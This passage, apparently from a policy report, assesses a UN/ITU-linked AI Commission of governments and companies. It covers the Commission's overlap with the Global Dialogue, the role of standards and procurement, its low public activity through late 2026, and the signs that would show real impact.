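Some Commissioners could meet part of the demand from Pakistan and Zambia without any agreement on regulation. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out computing power, Nvidia makes the chips, and several other Commissioners run investment funds or telecoms networks. A government that dislikes rules has little reason to object to a voluntary project. The likely disputes are over price and control. For example, Zambia might want its own engineers to run a data centre, while a cloud company might prefer to sell it a subscription.

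This supports Axios's guess about access, though Partner2Connect and other projects are already collecting money for it. At the Dialogue, UN Secretary-General António Guterres announced a Global Fund for AI and a network for building AI skills and capacity, according to Hickok and colleagues. If a Commissioner's company pledged money for a data centre in Zambia, all of these projects could plausibly count the pledge.

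### Standards and contracts

Technical standards may influence companies more than the Commission's appeals will. Philippe Metzger, who heads the International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body, told Stokel-Walker that following standards gives a company credibility and access to markets, and makes it "more bankable". If a hospital buys only AI systems that pass a certain test, for example, a supplier that ignores the test loses the sale. Companies get no comparable reward for answering the Commission's call to action, and lose nothing by ignoring it except perhaps some goodwill.

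In March 2025, ITU adopted a standard for comparing the performance of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most AI products. Supporters are now turning it into a working test system. People who design such tests have much influence over what counts as a safe model. This work happens in ITU's technical groups, so a government or company that wants to shape AI might reasonably send its best people to those groups and contribute only a speech to the Commission.

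The Commission could give standards more force, because many of its members buy AI. Pfizer, FedEx, Vodafone and ArcelorMittal could agree to buy only systems that have passed a particular safety test, and write that requirement into their contracts. Their suppliers would then have a legal duty to them without any new law. The governments on the Commission could do the same when they buy software. This approach would suit a group with no power to make rules, though it would be uncomfortable for the members who sell AI. No published document shows that Commissioners have considered it.

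### A forum for company leaders or one forum too many

Geneva already had a full calendar of meetings before the Commission existed. Digital Watch's *Why Geneva's AI week matters more than a single summit* described the Summit, the Dialogue and the WSIS Forum as "three overlapping forums". Before the event, ITU reported that Rein Tammsaar, the Dialogue's Estonian co-chair, had called the global AI landscape "very, very fragmented" and hoped the Dialogue would become a "Dialogue of the dialogues".

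The Commission and the Dialogue also cover similar subjects. According to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched*, the Dialogue is supposed to discuss safe and trustworthy AI, gaps in capacity and digital access, human rights, transparency and open-source AI, among other issues. The first two are close to two of the Commission's focus areas, AI Trust and AI Access. Only AI Impact, with its promise of public-private commitments, has no obvious equivalent on that list.

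ITU says the events have different purposes. Its *International efforts on AI and digital tech connect dialogue with action* (2026), published on the day of the first meeting, presents the Summit and the WSIS Forum as "connecting principles with practice" after the Dialogue. This division is sensible in theory, but there are few agreed principles to put into practice, since governments are not due to work out "common understandings" until the Dialogue's 2027 session.

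The better argument for a separate body is that it could let chief executives and ministers talk directly. Companies can take part in the Dialogue, but it had over 4,200 participants from more than 170 countries, according to the EEAS. Five-minute speeches from 170 governments would take more than 14 hours of a two-day meeting. A chief executive would have little chance of a real exchange with a minister. The Scientific Panel doesn't offer that chance either, because an executive cannot represent a company there.

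A group of 44 gives company leaders a place to negotiate with governments, which neither of the other two bodies was designed to do. Company leaders and governments can also meet elsewhere. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) announced a separate international summit at Palexpo on 21 and 22 June 2027, the fifth in a series on AI governance. It will include governments, companies, academics and civil society, and its theme, "Bridging Innovation and Trust", would also suit the Commission. A standing group still has an advantage over a summit that moves from host to host, because the same people can return a year later and ask each other what they did.

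The worry about duplication is therefore most convincing where the Commission plans to study AI. According to IISD (2026), the Panel has already reported on the opportunities and risks and warned that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. A second assessment from a group that includes the companies under discussion would be less credible, and governments might cite whichever one they preferred. The Commission could avoid this by accepting the Panel's findings and asking its members what they will do about them.

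Extra meetings are also a greater burden on small governments than on large ones. In 2027, a minister from Togo or Namibia could be expected at the Dialogue in New York in May, and then at the Swiss summit, the AI for Good Summit, the WSIS Forum and the Commission in Geneva in June. A company with a large policy department can easily send staff to all of these, but a small ministry may have to choose among them.

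### What has happened since 8 July

Apart from the general call for urgent action that ITU reported on 10 July, general searches up to early December 2026 found no report, formal call to action, pledge or further meeting by the Commission. Several events came close to its subject, and the public record for each is as follows:

- 21 September: ITU held its yearly event at UN headquarters during the General Assembly. ITU's *Digital@UNGA* (2026) describes an evening of discussion, demonstrations and commitments, with more than 100 partner sessions elsewhere. It doesn't mention the Commission.
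- 23 September: the media company GZERO Media interviewed Fred Werner of ITU about the risks and opportunities of AI. The published summary of GZERO Media's *Can AI work for everyone?* (2026) does not refer to the Commission, though it could have come up in the conversation.
- 23 September: Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was billed for a livestreamed discussion beside the General Assembly, which GZERO Media's *Join us Sept. 23 for a Global Stage livestream* (2026) had advertised four days earlier.
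- 16 and 17 November: ITU scheduled a programme on technology and climate at COP31, the UN climate conference in Antalya, where it promoted an "Antalya AI Pledge".
- November: ITU listed the next AI for Good Summit for 21 to 24 June 2027.

Smith's appearance is the only item on the list that involves a Commissioner's public statements on AI. The event's description covers how a human-centred approach to AI could help with pressing social problems, and GZERO Media's *How can AI enhance human progress?* (2026) introduces the discussion with a question about keeping AI under human control. Both subjects are relevant to the Commission, but Smith often speaks about AI as Microsoft's president, and neither description presents him as a Commissioner. The event is therefore weak evidence that the Commission is active.

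The Commission missed an opportunity at the General Assembly, at least in public. Many heads of state and company leaders are in New York that week, and ITU held its own event where the Commission could have announced a first project. Commissioners may well have met privately, but there is no sign of it in the published descriptions.

The climate pledge makes the gap more noticeable. ITU credits the pledge to itself and the COP presidency, and says it is meant to use AI for sustainable development and make AI itself more sustainable. ITU put this named pledge in front of possible signatories within months of the July meeting, without involving the Commission as far as its announcements show. The pledge may not be kept, so it doesn't make the climate work a success, but it suggests that the Commission's silence has little to do with ITU's ability to draft a document.

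Five months of quiet is still weak evidence that the Commission has failed. It promised to meet once a year, not to publish every few months, and a large joint investment could easily take more than five months to negotiate. But by December there was no public sign of a working group, a timetable or a named person in charge of any focus area.

The second meeting will probably fall during the Summit in June 2027, although no date has been announced. ITU describes its Summit as back-to-back with the Swiss one, but the published dates overlap on 21 and 22 June. The timing could help the Commission, since the Swiss summit may bring in governments that have no seat on the Commission. It could also leave Commissioners less time together and make journalists less interested in what they decide.

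### Signs that would count

A pledge would be good evidence against the sceptics if outsiders could check it. "We will expand access to AI in Africa" commits nobody to anything specific. A promise by a named cloud company to give universities in Namibia and Togo a set amount of free computing time by June 2029 would be much better, because the universities could say whether they received it. The money would also have to be new, since large companies announce investments all the time and could easily repeat an existing one at the Commission.

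| Sign | Counts against the sceptics if | Proves little if |
|---|---|---|
| A funded commitment | It names who pays, how much and by when | The company had announced the same money before |
| A change in a company's practice | It costs the company something and applies where no law requires it | The company was already planning it or had to do it by law |
| A change in government policy | A government adopts a recommendation and says where it came from | A minister on the Commission praises the call without acting on it |
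| A position on a divisive subject | Members name specific duties for companies that sell AI | The text asks everyone to support "trust" |
| Use by a government without a seat | The United States, China or the EU takes up a proposal | An official welcomes the Commission in a speech |

A company's change of practice would be the most impressive of these and the hardest to credit to the Commission. If Microsoft began to publish more safety tests in African languages next year, the reason might be the Commission, a customer, a new law or a decision Microsoft made in 2025. The case for the Commission's influence would be stronger if several Commissioners' companies made the same change at about the same time and competitors outside the group, such as OpenAI and Meta, did not. Joint projects are easier to judge. If a mobile operator, a chip company and a ministry with no previous agreement announced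 one after meeting at the Commission, the Commission would deserve some of the credit.

The sceptics' case would be stronger if the second meeting ended, like the first, with a general appeal and no names or dates. It would also be stronger if a series of commitments covered access but not trust, which is almost exactly what Axios predicted. Attendance matters too, and ITU could publish it at no cost. If most chief executives sent deputies in June 2027, the Commission would lose its main advantage over the Dialogue, which is that the people in the room can make decisions.
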